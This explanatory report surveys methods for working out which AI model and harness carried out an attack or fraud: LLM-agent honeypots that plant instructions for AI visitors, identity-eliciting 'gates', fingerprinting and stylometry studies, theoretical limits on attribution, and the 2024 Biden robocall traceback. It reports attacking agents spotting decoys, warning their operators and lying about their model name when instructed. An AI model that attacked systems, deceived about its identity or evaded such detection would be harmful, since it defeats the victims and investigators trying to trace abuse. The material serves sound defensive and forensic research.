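Knowing the model still helps a little, because investigators can download the same weights and test how it behaves. They should also check where the model ran, since the attackers that Unit 42 and CERT-UA studied ran open-weight models on a company's servers.

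## Decoy systems that reveal which model is attacking

An attacker who makes none of these mistakes leaves evidence only on the victim's systems. Defenders can learn more from that evidence if they have set up a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do. In 2024 researchers began building honeypots to find out whether a visitor was a language model. By November 2026 they could often use some of these honeypots to identify the model and its harness.

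### Eight possible agents in eight million attempts

Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe one of the earliest of these decoy systems. They set up decoy servers at ten internet addresses, with what looked like weakly protected remote logins. The servers' greetings, command results and files contained planted instructions for a language model, such as to enter a meaningless command before continuing its task. An ordinary attack program wouldn't follow these instructions because it can't interpret text. A person might follow them, but would need several seconds to read and type, whereas the researchers' own test agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds.

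A visitor that followed a planted instruction counted as a potential AI agent, and one that also replied quickly counted as a confirmed agent. One visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers thought it was more likely a person.

In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight came from potential AI agents. A slightly earlier count, in the blog post *hunting for ai hackers llm agent honeypot*, listed seven potential agents and one confirmed. The latest figures on the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, are from December 2025 and show 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

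These counts are a poor measure of how common AI attackers are now, because they cover one type of service and leave out any agent that noticed the planted text and ignored it. The time limit is also outdated. In a recording that Pasquini and colleagues published in 2026, the model Kimi-K3 took roughly four to nine seconds per message, so the 2024 test would probably have classified it as human. But most of those messages were whole paragraphs, which nobody could have composed and typed that fast. Timing is still useful if investigators compare it with how much the visitor wrote.

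The counts show how hard it is to find agents in ordinary internet traffic. Even if all eight potential agents were real and a detector caught every one, a false-positive rate of 0.1% over the same 8,130,731 attempts would produce about 8,130 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct. To get as many correct alarms as false ones, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million.

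If agents were more common and made 1% of the attempts, the same detector would raise about ten correct alarms for each false one. Nobody seems to know the real share. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that policymakers lack the data to assess the threat. They recommend that organisations already running honeypots start collecting data on agents, which seems an easy way to begin.

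Defenders can also improve the odds by choosing where to put the decoy. A server on the open internet attracts millions of automated login attempts. A decoy inside a pension fund's private network has no legitimate users, so its owners can investigate every visit.

### Making identification part of the attacker's task

A planted instruction may reveal that a visitor is a language model, but investigators also want to know which one. Pasquini and colleagues' *Say Shibboleth* addresses this problem for a defender who controls only the decoy. Like any victim, the defender sees only what the agent does there and can't put test questions to the model directly.

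The defender can decide what the agent has to do to reach its goal. One decoy offers access credentials for a group of electricity substations. Before releasing them, the server requires the agent to state which model it uses and to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Real companies require similar paperwork, so the request looks normal. The researchers call each of these steps a gate. They call a gate designed to yield identifying evidence a shibboleth trap, after the biblical story in which a speaker's pronunciation gave him away.

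Pasquini and colleagues compared a gate of this kind with planted instructions, using five models. The gate obtained the attacking model's true name in 14 of 15 runs. The planted instructions told the agent to report its model to a particular address, and none of those 30 runs produced the true name. The agents sent 27 messages to that address, but these were empty or contained a placeholder or a false name. A defender could still have learned from them that a language model was probably present.

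The planted instructions also exposed the decoy. In the runs the researchers could fairly assess, every agent recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and 12 of 21 called the server a honeypot or trap. They kept attacking but told their operator. No agent treated the gate's question as hostile during the attack. Investigators who want to keep watching an intruder would therefore do better with a gate, since an operator who learns of the decoy may abandon the attack or start giving false information.

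### Measuring how much a gate reveals

Some gates are more informative than others. Almost any agent will request a website's front page in the same way, but two agents are unlikely to write the same risk assessment. The researchers measure this with the total variation distance, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. If one agent gives each possible input x with probability P(x) and another gives it with probability Q(x), the distance between them is:

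TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

An agent here means a particular model in a particular harness. The distance between two agents is 0 if they behave identically and 1 if their inputs never overlap. A gate's discriminative power, δ, is the expected distance over pairs of different agents.

Suppose a gate requires a log entry, and the defender notes only whether the entry mentions a backup plan. Three invented models run in the same harness. Heron mentions a backup plan in 90% of entries, Egret in 20% and Bittern in 30%. Because there are only two possible outcomes, the distance between two models is the difference between their rates. It is 0.7 for Heron and Egret, 0.6 for Heron and Bittern, and 0.1 for Egret and Bittern, so δ, the average of these distances, is about 0.47.

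If two models are equally likely, the best guess from one entry is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. An investigator could therefore choose correctly between Heron and Egret 85% of the time, but between Egret and Bittern only 55% of the time. A gate can separate models fairly well on average and still be nearly useless for the two that an investigator needs to tell apart.

Nobody can calculate δ exactly for real agents, because that would require knowing everything they might write. Pasquini and colleagues instead used Claude Opus 5 to design traps and ran simulated attacks on them. Another AI agent then tried to sort recordings of the attacks by attacker, without being told which attacker had produced each one. The team also interviewed the attacking agents afterwards, asking, for example, whether they had suspected a honeypot, and had the traps revised accordingly.

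### From the evidence to a name

The traps collect declared evidence, which is what the agent says it is, and behavioural evidence, which is how it writes and acts. To identify the model, the researchers use a simple procedure:

1. Go through the declared names in order, discarding any that are malformed, are placeholders or appear on a list of names that agents often borrow.
2. If a valid name remains, take the first one as the answer.
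3. If none remains, compare the agent's writing with stored profiles of known models and choose the closest.

The list of borrowed names makes identification more accurate. The first name an agent gave was right in 76% of runs, while the first valid name was right in 89%. In the tests, 13 of the 15 models at some point claimed to be a retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an official who read only the first name in a log could easily call Anthropic about another company's model.

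A program compares writing by breaking each text into overlapping strings of two to five characters and counting them, giving less weight to strings that are common everywhere. It averages the counts over everything the agent wrote, then measures how closely the result resembles each stored profile built from simulated attacks on the same trap. Adding a new model takes only a few more simulated attacks and doesn't require retraining the classifier.

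Suppose the pension fund from the earlier example has a decoy payment server. An agent identifies its model to the server first as GPT-4o, which is on the list of borrowed names, and then as "test-model", a placeholder. The procedure discards both names. The agent has also written four reasons for changing bank details, and their similarity to the stored profiles is 0.61 for Heron, 0.34 for Egret and 0.12 for Bittern, so the procedure selects Heron. If the agent had declared itself to be Egret, the procedure would have stopped without comparing the writing.

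Identifying the harness requires different evidence, because the harness has little influence on the model's prose but does affect how the agent handles a service's responses. Some harnesses hide part of a password before passing text to the model, so the model later tries to log in with a shortened version. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a slow command run and in whether they run several commands at once. One trap, which poses as a system for updating a fleet of computers, tests for all three behaviors.

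For each observation, the investigator lists the harnesses that could have produced it, then keeps only those on every list. Suppose an agent logs in with a three-part access token exactly as it appeared in the decoy's files. Hermes Agent and OpenClaw would have hidden part of the token, which leaves OpenCode and Claude Code. Suppose also that the way a slow request ended fits only OpenClaw and OpenCode. OpenCode is then the only harness on both lists. If no harness is on every list, the agent was probably using one that the investigator doesn't know, or the model did something that imitated another harness.

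### What the 90% depends on

Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them in each of three harnesses: Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 ran in Claude Code. The agents had seven kinds of attack task, such as collecting credentials or getting in unnoticed, each worded five ways. To see whether the text classifier would work on unfamiliar attackers, the researchers built its profiles without one harness or one kind of task, then tested it on what they had left out.

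The table gives the share of runs in which each type of evidence identified the right model. The credentials server is the decoy that holds the substation credentials, and the approval desk is a decoy office that reviews proposed changes.

| Evidence | Attacker's harness and task | Credentials server | Approval desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name only | Any | 88% | 90% |
| Writing only | Both known | 45% | 54% |
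| Writing only | Unfamiliar task | 36% | 54% |
| Writing only | Unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% |
| Declared name, then writing | Any | 90–91% | 92% |

The headline figure of about 90% therefore comes mostly from agents giving their own names. It barely changes with an unfamiliar harness or task because the agents name themselves just as readily. Guesses based on writing alone are right about half the time, compared with 7% for random guesses among the 15 candidates.

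A shortlist of three models would be more useful in the first hours of an incident, because an official can call three developers in an afternoon. The right model was among the classifier's top three guesses in 54% to 78% of runs, depending on the trap and the conditions.

Accuracy also varied between models. The combined procedure identified Grok-4.6 in every run and Hy3 in 79% of runs. Using writing alone, the classifier recognised Grok-4.6 in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 21%. The study included few of the most capable proprietary models because they tended to refuse the attack tasks. The researchers could include Claude Opus 5 only through a programme for vetted security work.

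The harness results are stronger in one respect, because they don't require the agent to say anything about itself. The fleet trap identified the right one of four harnesses in 92% of runs. The researchers wrote its rules before the test, from the source code of about twenty harnesses. In 44% of runs the answer was based on a firm observation, and these answers were always right. Most of the other answers were based on weaker signs that could have come from the model rather than the harness. Three of the six errors came from sessions of only four to six requests, so an agent that leaves quickly may not reveal enough to identify its harness.

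Claude Code's 96% is harder to interpret because it ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the trap might have detected a habit of the model rather than the harness. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) avoids this problem for three open-source web agents by running them all on GPT-5.4-mini, so differences between them come from the harness. It treats the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents as packages of model and harness, which may be enough to decide whom to call.

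### Agents that conceal their model

An attacker who knows about these traps can tell the agent to lie about its name. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on the approval desk with six models, instructing each to give one of three false names. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs. The accuracy of identification by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, and so did that of the combined procedure, which accepted any valid name.

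The instruction hardly changed the writing. The classifier recognised the right model in 81% of runs without it and 77% with it. These figures are higher than those in the table, but the test used only six models and one task, and the profiles already covered every model, harness and task involved. The difference between the two figures is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

The researchers suggest accepting a declared name only if the defender holds a profile of that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. In the same test, this raised accuracy against lying agents from 8% to 79% without lowering it for honest ones. The rule worked because the three false names belonged to models without profiles, so it isn't a general defense against lying. Investigators would be wise to compare the writing even when the name looks valid, and to treat a mismatch between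 the two as a reason for doubt.

### Why Trace's 98% isn't a better result

Trace, an earlier method by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), identifies an agent's model family from the commands it types on a honeypot. It works without the agent stating its name or writing any prose. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it identified the correct family in 98% of sessions across seven models.

However, the test was easier. It had only one model from each family, so Trace didn't have to recognise the family's other releases. The classifier had already seen every attacker, and all the sessions came from a single scenario modelled on a hacking competition. Using a single scenario could matter, since Shibboleth's text classifier dropped from 45% to 36% on one trap when the task was unfamiliar. Trace might still do well on new tasks, but its 98% result doesn't show that. Commands would be worth adding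 to the other evidence, and one of the Shibboleth traps already records them but doesn't yet use them for identification.

Many of the agents on government websites in 2026 were looking up facts and would never have typed a command on a server. For agents like these, *FP-Agent* (2026) used a decoy website where seven browsing agents and some human volunteers booked flights, shopped and used a forum. Technical details of the browser did little to distinguish agents that shared them. Differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from people and from one another.

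A government could collect such data on its own sites without a separate decoy, but this wouldn't have worked for the requests to the Canadian archive because they came through Arquivo.pt.

### Using a decoy during an incident

A decoy can identify only the agents that visit it. If the pension fund has no decoy when the intruder arrives, a decoy elsewhere will help only if the same agent also attacks it, and someone will still have to show that the two attackers were the same.

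Setting up a decoy during an attack may be possible if the design is ready. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had a language model read an application's source code and plan false pages and credentials for it. Planning typically took 7 to 16 minutes per application. When a visitor used the false pages or credentials, or made a recognisable attack, a router sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

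The decoys were meant to protect the real system, not to identify the model, and they protected it well. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 test applications without the decoys and five with them. For ARTEX, the framework in the FBI's warning, the count fell from 20 to none, although only 31 of the 40 runs with decoys were valid. A combined system could keep an agent busy on the copy while investigators collected its writing. Nobody appears to have tested this, and ARTEX was not among the four harnesses in the Shibboleth test. Roh and colleagues point out that an attacker who returned under a new identity would start again on the real system as an unknown visitor.

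Agents may also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a study by Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis in which an attacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues, and in 19% without them. Decoys that become well known will probably need regular replacement.

Unknown models are a more immediate problem. The text classifier always chooses the closest profile, even if none is close. If an unlisted model scored 0.14 against Heron, 0.12 against Egret and 0.11 against Bittern, the classifier would still name Heron. An investigator should therefore ask for the scores as well as the name. *Known By Their Actions* (2026), which identifies browsing agents from their actions on a website, addresses this problem in one test by leaving each agent out of the training data in turn and checking whether the classifier labels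 it as unknown. The paper also assumes that the website's owner already knows the visitor is an automated agent, which is often the first thing a government needs to find out.

The names that agents declare can help identify new models because they don't require a profile. In a small trial on the real internet, a Shibboleth trap recorded an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Neither the model nor the harness had been in the tests. The identification presumably came from what the agent declared, so it would be wrong if the declaration was false. Fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular purpose, are even harder to identify. The extra training could change a model's style, and the experiments covered only 15 standard releases.

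Even a 90% accurate method can be unreliable when it identifies a model that attackers rarely use. Suppose one of the 15 models carried out 10 of 1,000 attacks, and the method's errors were spread evenly across the other models. The method would correctly attribute nine of those 10 attacks to the rare model. It would also misidentify 99 of the other 990 attacks and attribute about seven of them to the rare model. Only nine of the roughly 16 attacks attributed to the rare model would be correctly identified. Officials would want a second kind of evidence before doing more than asking that model's developer questions.

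Correctly identifying a model may also explain only part of an attack, because attackers already divide their work among several models and vendors, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn. A decoy that recorded only the break-in could miss a second model sorting the stolen files elsewhere.

None of this evidence identifies an account, but a decoy can give a vendor a likely model, exact times and the agent's own words. If the vendor hosts that model, one of its session logs should also contain the four reasons the agent wrote for the pension fund's decoy, and the vendor can search for them.

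## Recognising a model from its answers and its prose

Decoys help only when an agent attacks a server. Fraud and propaganda usually reach people directly, so the main evidence is what a model wrote. Suppose retired teachers in the pension fund's county get emails linking to a chat window, where a "pension adviser" asks for their bank details. While the chat window is open, an investigator can question the adviser and compare its answers with those of known models. Once the fraudsters close it, the investigator has only the emails and doesn't know what instructions produced them.

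### Questioning a service

Asking the adviser which model it runs on may not help. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, and that Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their method, also called LLMmap, sends the service eight fixed questions and uses a neural network trained on known models' answers to match the replies to a model.

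The researchers looked for questions that different models answer differently but each model answers in much the same way, whatever its setup. The setup includes the operator's instructions, the randomness of the output and any documents the service looks up. "What's the size of your training set?" works well even though models often make up the answer, because each version tends to make up a different one. A question that is little help by itself can still be worth including if it distinguishes a few models that the other questions don't separate.

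One form of the matcher picks from 42 known model versions and was right more than 95% of the time. Another turns the eight answers into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that investigators can store and compare, so they can add new models later.

LLMmap did much worse when other researchers tried it on services with longer and more varied instructions, such as a medical assistant and a shopping adviser. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) report that it picked the right model from 27 candidates only 37% of the time when its stored fingerprints came from models with general instructions. When the fingerprints covered a wider range of instructions and there were only 12 candidates, it was right 57% of the time. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

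Their method, AdaptPrint, relies more on the service's own answers:

1. It asks a question that suits the service, such as how to choose between a lump sum and a monthly pension.
2. It puts the same question to each candidate model.
3. It gives each candidate the first part of the service's answer and compares the candidate's continuation with the rest of the real answer.
4. It asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question about that answer.
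5. It scores how similar the replies are in meaning and wording, and picks the candidate with the highest total.

The third step works because a model's own text is usually more predictable to it than to other models. Li and colleagues tested 12 models, each with 18 different sets of instructions. Using three opening questions, AdaptPrint picked the right model in 80.6% of these tests and ranked it in the top three in 90.3%.

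AdaptPrint's questions attract less attention than LLMmap's. A filter for off-topic requests flagged LLMmap's questions in 133 of 144 cases and AdaptPrint's in 3 of 54. In a real fraud, an odd question might get a refusal or alert the fraudsters to the investigation. AdaptPrint costs about four cents per service, so an investigator could afford to use it in the first hour.

AdaptPrint can also return "none of these" when its two best candidates have nearly equal scores. A stricter threshold rejects more unknown models but discards more correct identifications. The method assumes that one model gives all the answers, so it could give a wrong result for a service that switches between models.

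### When somebody has altered the model

Criminals who download a model can fine-tune it on their own material. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest of the same name, which was an early attempt to trace such models. Thirteen teams had five weeks to query 12 fine-tuned models and match them to the public base models they came from. Teams could use the base models freely, but the organisers broke ties by counting queries to the fine-tuned models, since a real investigator would want to avoid being noticed.

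The winner matched seven of the 12 models correctly, using 1,212 queries, and three other teams got six right. The top three teams worked by hand. They asked about the current president or COVID-19 to find out when a model's training data ended, and tried Chinese and Indian languages to see which ones it had learned. Two contestants noticed that two of the models took much longer to load, and matched them to the largest base models.

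*Artificial Interrogation for Attributing Language Models* (2022) describes an automated competition entry that finished fourth. The entry was based on the assumption that a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's vocabulary and style. The organisers' automated method also got six right, but needed 500,000 queries.

Nine teams recognised a model that wrote computer code. Nobody recognised a version of GPT-2 trained on medical papers about COVID-19, perhaps because the pandemic began after GPT-2's release. Merkhofer and colleagues concede that this sort of reasoning won't work for long lists of base models, especially if the models share training data.

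Researchers now compare methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark with 149 model versions built on seven base models. For each pair of models, a method has to decide whether one derives from the other. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), these versions include fine-tuned models, mergers of two models, and distilled models, which have learned from another model's outputs. They also include unchanged models with different instructions or the ability to look up documents. A positive result therefore identifies a model's ancestor but doesn't show who altered the model, and the ancestor's developer may not have been involved.

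Shao and colleagues' own method, ZeroPrint, makes small changes to the wording of a question and measures how the answer changes. It represents both changes as lists of numbers, Δx for the question and Δy for the answer, and estimates a table of numbers J such that:

Δy ≈ J Δx

The model's fingerprint, J, is an estimate of how its output responds to changes in its input. The technique is called zeroth-order gradient estimation because it makes this estimate without looking inside the model. Shao and colleagues prove that this response carries more information about a model's parameters than the output alone. However, the proof is approximate and covers one simplified unit of a neural network, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

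Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, swap neighbouring letters in the questions and record how each model's answers change. If sᵢ is the change in the source model's answer after the i-th alteration, tᵢ is the change in the target's, and s̄ and t̄ are the averages over all K alterations, the score is:

score = (1/K) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) · (tᵢ − t̄)

Subtracting the average removes the part of a model's response that is common to all misspellings and leaves the part specific to each one. The score is high when both models respond similarly to the same misspellings. When Han and colleagues shuffled the target's changes so that they no longer lined up with the source's, the method did no better than guessing.

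The table compares these methods with two others on LeaFBench. AUC is the chance that a method scores a related pair of models above an unrelated pair, so guessing would give 0.5. The last column shows the share of related pairs a method catches when it wrongly flags at most 1% of unrelated pairs.

| Method | What it uses | AUC | Related pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Answers and a trained matcher | 0.632 | 25% |
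| ZeroPrint | Answers | 0.720 | 37% |
| SetPrint | Answers | 0.776 | 40% |
| LLM DNA | Answers and a trained classifier | 0.806 | 29% |
| REEF | The inside of the model | 0.896 | 63% |

SetPrint catches more related pairs than any other method here that uses only answers, but still misses 60% of them. Some of its lead over ZeroPrint may come from the limit of 200 queries per model. When Shao and colleagues tripled the number of queries by using more variations of each question, ZeroPrint's AUC rose to 0.778.

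These scores combine slight and heavy alterations, and there is less evidence about fine-tuning alone. Li and colleagues tested AdaptPrint on two fine-tuned versions of a Llama model, each with six settings, but not on LeaFBench. AdaptPrint ranked the right parent first in eight of the 12 trials and in the top three in nine. This is a modest drop from its results on unaltered models, but two models are too few to establish a rate. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a larger drop for LLMmap, which ranked the right parent first for only five of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 11.

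If police seize the computer that runs the model, they can examine the model's internals, which is more informative than questioning it. REEF's results give some idea of how much this access helps, and Shao and colleagues cite near-perfect results for methods that compare the weights directly. Liu and colleagues caution that such comparisons are typically weak if somebody has merged or distilled the model.

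### Working from the text alone

An investigator who has only the emails can't choose the questions, but the text may still be distinctive, even if the developer hasn't deliberately marked it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It picked the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

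Much of the difference between the models is in their choice of words. A classifier still correctly identified the model 88.9% of the time when the texts had no punctuation or formatting and their words were in random order. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Longer texts were easier to classify, up to about 256 tokens (words or parts of words), so accuracy would probably be lower for a two-line phishing message.

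The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers, and they trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. To use this method, an investigator would have to know or guess that somebody had rewritten the emails, and then prepare similar samples. Some of a model's habits therefore survive rewriting, but a classifier trained only on original texts might not recognise them.

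Models from the same family are much harder to tell apart than models from different families. Among four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, a classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports 80.4% accuracy in identifying the family from a single text, but only 49.6% for the individual model. An official who only needs to know which developer to call may not need the exact version.

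A model missing from the classifier's training data causes a worse problem, because the classifier attributes its text to another model. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's texts to ChatGPT. An official who trusted that result would contact OpenAI about a model made by xAI. The models in the study date from 2024, so investigators would need samples from current releases before using such a classifier today.

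A model's prose can also help identify which other model's text it was trained on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on text written by Llama and the other on text written by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma themselves on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy in telling those two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Emails that sound like ChatGPT may therefore come from another company's model that was trained on ChatGPT's writing.

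### Whether tracing is possible even in principle

Better classifiers may solve some of these problems, but there could be a limit to what any classifier can do. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) studies this with a 1967 mathematical model of learning. It treats a language model as the set of all texts the model can produce. An investigator sees an endless sequence of texts from one model and guesses the source after each text. Every text the model can produce appears at least once, in an order chosen by an adversary. The investigator succeeds if, whatever the order, every guess is right from some point on.

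Whether this is possible depends on how many candidates there are and whether they differ in what they can write or only in how often they write it:

| Candidates | Models differ in which texts they can produce | Models may differ only in how probable each text is |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list | Identification is possible | Identification can fail, even with two models |
| An infinite list | Identification can fail | Identification can fail |

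If the list of candidate models is finite and the models can produce different texts, the investigator eventually sees texts that distinguish the source from the other models. An infinite list can prevent this. For example, one model might be able to write any number of x's in a row, while an endless series of others can write at most one, two, three, and so on. However long the strings so far, one of the limited models could have written them all, so the investigator can never be sure that the source is the unlimited one.

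The result for two models is closest to real life, because large language models can be made to write almost anything and differ mainly in what they tend to write. In the paper's example, both models can produce every string of x's, but with different probabilities. The adversary can present the strings in the same order, from shortest to longest, whichever model is the source, and the investigator then learns nothing from the sequence.

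That adversary hides the information a real investigator would use. The probabilities in the example imply that half of the first model's strings have an odd length, compared with five-sixths of the second's. Suppose an investigator sees 50 strings drawn at random and blames the second model if at least 34 have an odd length, and the first model otherwise. Whichever model is the source, the investigator will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

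Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal such differences, but argue that if attribution fails with unlimited data, it must fail when data is scarce. That argument is too strong, because in the two-model case the failure comes from the order of the texts, not the amount of data. Fraudsters choose which emails to send, which could distort the frequencies, but they're unlikely to disguise the frequencies as perfectly as the imaginary adversary does. The theorem rules out guaranteed identification in the worst case, but an investigator who has a short list of candidate models and can tolerate some rate of error doesn't need a guarantee.

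The number of possible sources is a more practical concern. Cebrian and colleagues counted 359 language models and 112 datasets as of January 2025. Fine-tuning each open model on at most one dataset at a time could produce more than 30,000 variants, and that number was doubling about every six months. Many of these possible variants probably don't exist.

Computing power is less of an obstacle in a single incident. By the paper's optimistic estimate, the supercomputer Frontier could compare a text of 100,000 tokens with all the models in the data in 1.3 seconds. The estimate of 200 years is for checking everything that Americans generate with AI in a year. An investigator would have more trouble getting access to the models, because outsiders can't run many of the closed ones themselves.

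### How much a match is worth

The value of a match depends on how many other models could have been the source. A likelihood ratio, L, measures how many times more often a test gives a particular result when the suspect is the source than when it isn't. On LeaFBench, SetPrint can flag 40% of related pairs and 1% of unrelated ones, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 40. If there are N suspects, all equally likely beforehand, and a test of Heron gives a match, the chance that Heron is the source is:

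L / (L + N − 1)

The table gives this chance for a likelihood ratio of 40 and for a much better, invented test with a ratio of 1,000.

| Suspects | Chance that it is Heron, L = 40 | Chance that it is Heron, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 15 | 74% | 98.6% |
| 300 | 12% | 77% |
| 30,000 | 0.1% | 3% |

The same match can therefore be strong evidence or almost worthless, depending on how many candidate models are on the list. Investigators need a good reason for keeping the list short, such as knowing which models the fraudsters had access to. If they leave out the real source, the percentages are meaningless. The formula also assumes that the test distinguishes Heron equally well from every other candidate, which won't be true of closely related models. It would be safer to treat the whole family as one candidate.

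Extra emails from the same campaign add less evidence than independent matches would. Two independent matches, each with a ratio of 40, would give a combined ratio of 1,600. But emails from one campaign probably come from similar instructions, so the same coincidence could mislead the test each time.

A 74% chance is enough to justify calling Heron's developer first, or the companies that host Heron if it is an open-weight model. If the match is wrong, the call wastes a little time, and the official can move on to the next company. Each company will need the exact text and times of the investigator's questions to the pension adviser so that it can search its logs.

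A public accusation needs much more evidence. Chaudhari, who founded the 2022 challenge, hoped that model attribution would let investigators tell the people behind bot attacks, "We have traced this attack back to you. Stop immediately!" But even the 99.8% in the table is only the chance that Heron wrote the emails, so a government would still have to identify the account and the person using it.

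## The New Hampshire robocall of 2024, and marks placed in AI output

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November. The White House confirmed the next day that the recording was fake.

Investigators analysed the sound of the recording and followed the phone companies' records of the calls, since they could not question a recording as they can a chatbot. The sound analysis led them to ElevenLabs, the company whose software had made the voice, and the phone records led them to Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had ordered the calls.

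### The sound of the call

Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, published its analysis on 25 January. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, explains that Pindrop's software removed silence and noise from the 39-second clip and cut it into 155 quarter-second segments. The software then compared the clip with samples from 122 text-to-speech (TTS) systems. Pindrop found a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components".

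Balasubramaniyan is Pindrop's chief executive and was promoting its product, but the answer seems to have been right. NBC News reported that the man who made the recording used ElevenLabs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, later cited that report.

ElevenLabs' own detector was much less reliable on this call. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) report in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* that it gave the phone recording a 2% likelihood of being synthetic or made with ElevenLabs. When they tried the version that Pindrop had cleaned, it gave 84%. A moderator on the company's support forum explained that the detector worked only on the original file, which nobody outside the company had. An official who relied on the 2% result would have wrongly ruled out ElevenLabs. PolitiFact, which tried four detectors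 on the call in March 2024, quotes an expert's warning that "You cannot rely on audio deepfake detectors today".

ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings, traced the recording to a user and suspended the account, according to one unnamed source. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) dates the news to 26 January, five days after the calls. Users had to pay for voice cloning by credit card, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether the company gave the payment details to the authorities. Eleven days after that news, the state attorney general's office still could not confirm that the recording came from ElevenLabs, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024).

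### The telephone records

Voters' screens showed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the robocalls. By about 8 p.m. the former chair had received 11 calls from unfamiliar numbers, and reported the matter to the attorney general's office the next morning.

State investigators asked the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, to find the real source. A traceback starts with a call somebody received and works backwards, with each company identifying whoever passed the call to it. The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) sets out the chain. Lingo Telecom was the first carrier for many of the calls, and its customer was Life Corporation. Life identified a related company, Voice Broadcasting, as the user of its equipment. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer.

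The Traceback Group identified Lingo and Life in a response dated 31 January. On 6 February, the attorney general named Life, which had transmitted the calls, and its founding owner, Walter Monk, as the source. The announcement did not identify Kramer, who had ordered the calls. Life named him in a subpoena response dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls.

Kramer had falsified only the number that voters saw, and each company that carried the calls still knew which of its customers had sent them. He had wrongly told the man who made the recording that the false number made the call impossible to trace.

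| | Sound of the call | Telephone records |
|---|---|---|
| First company identified | ElevenLabs, on 25 January | Lingo, by 31 January |
| Account or customer | An ElevenLabs account, suspended by 26 January | Life Corporation, by 31 January |
| Person | Presumably the man who made the recording | Kramer, by 7 February |
| Use in the FCC's fines | Background | Main evidence |

The man who made the recording received $150 for it. Kramer later said the man didn't know how Kramer would use it, so investigators with the account holder's name would still have had to connect the recording to Kramer. That could have been quick, because the man had Kramer's emails, including the script. If ElevenLabs had given investigators the account details in January, they might have questioned the man about four weeks before he came forward on 23 February. Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

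Neither trail could have stopped the calls, which had ended by 7:12 p.m. on the Sunday, about an hour after they began. The telephone trail may have helped prevent a second round, because Lingo suspended Life's service after learning of the investigation.

### What the fines were for

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID. It verified 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, charged $1,000 for each verified call and doubled the total because the offence was serious. The law on caller ID applies whatever a call contains. The fake voice helped to show that Kramer meant to deceive voters, but the fine did not depend on which company's software had produced it.

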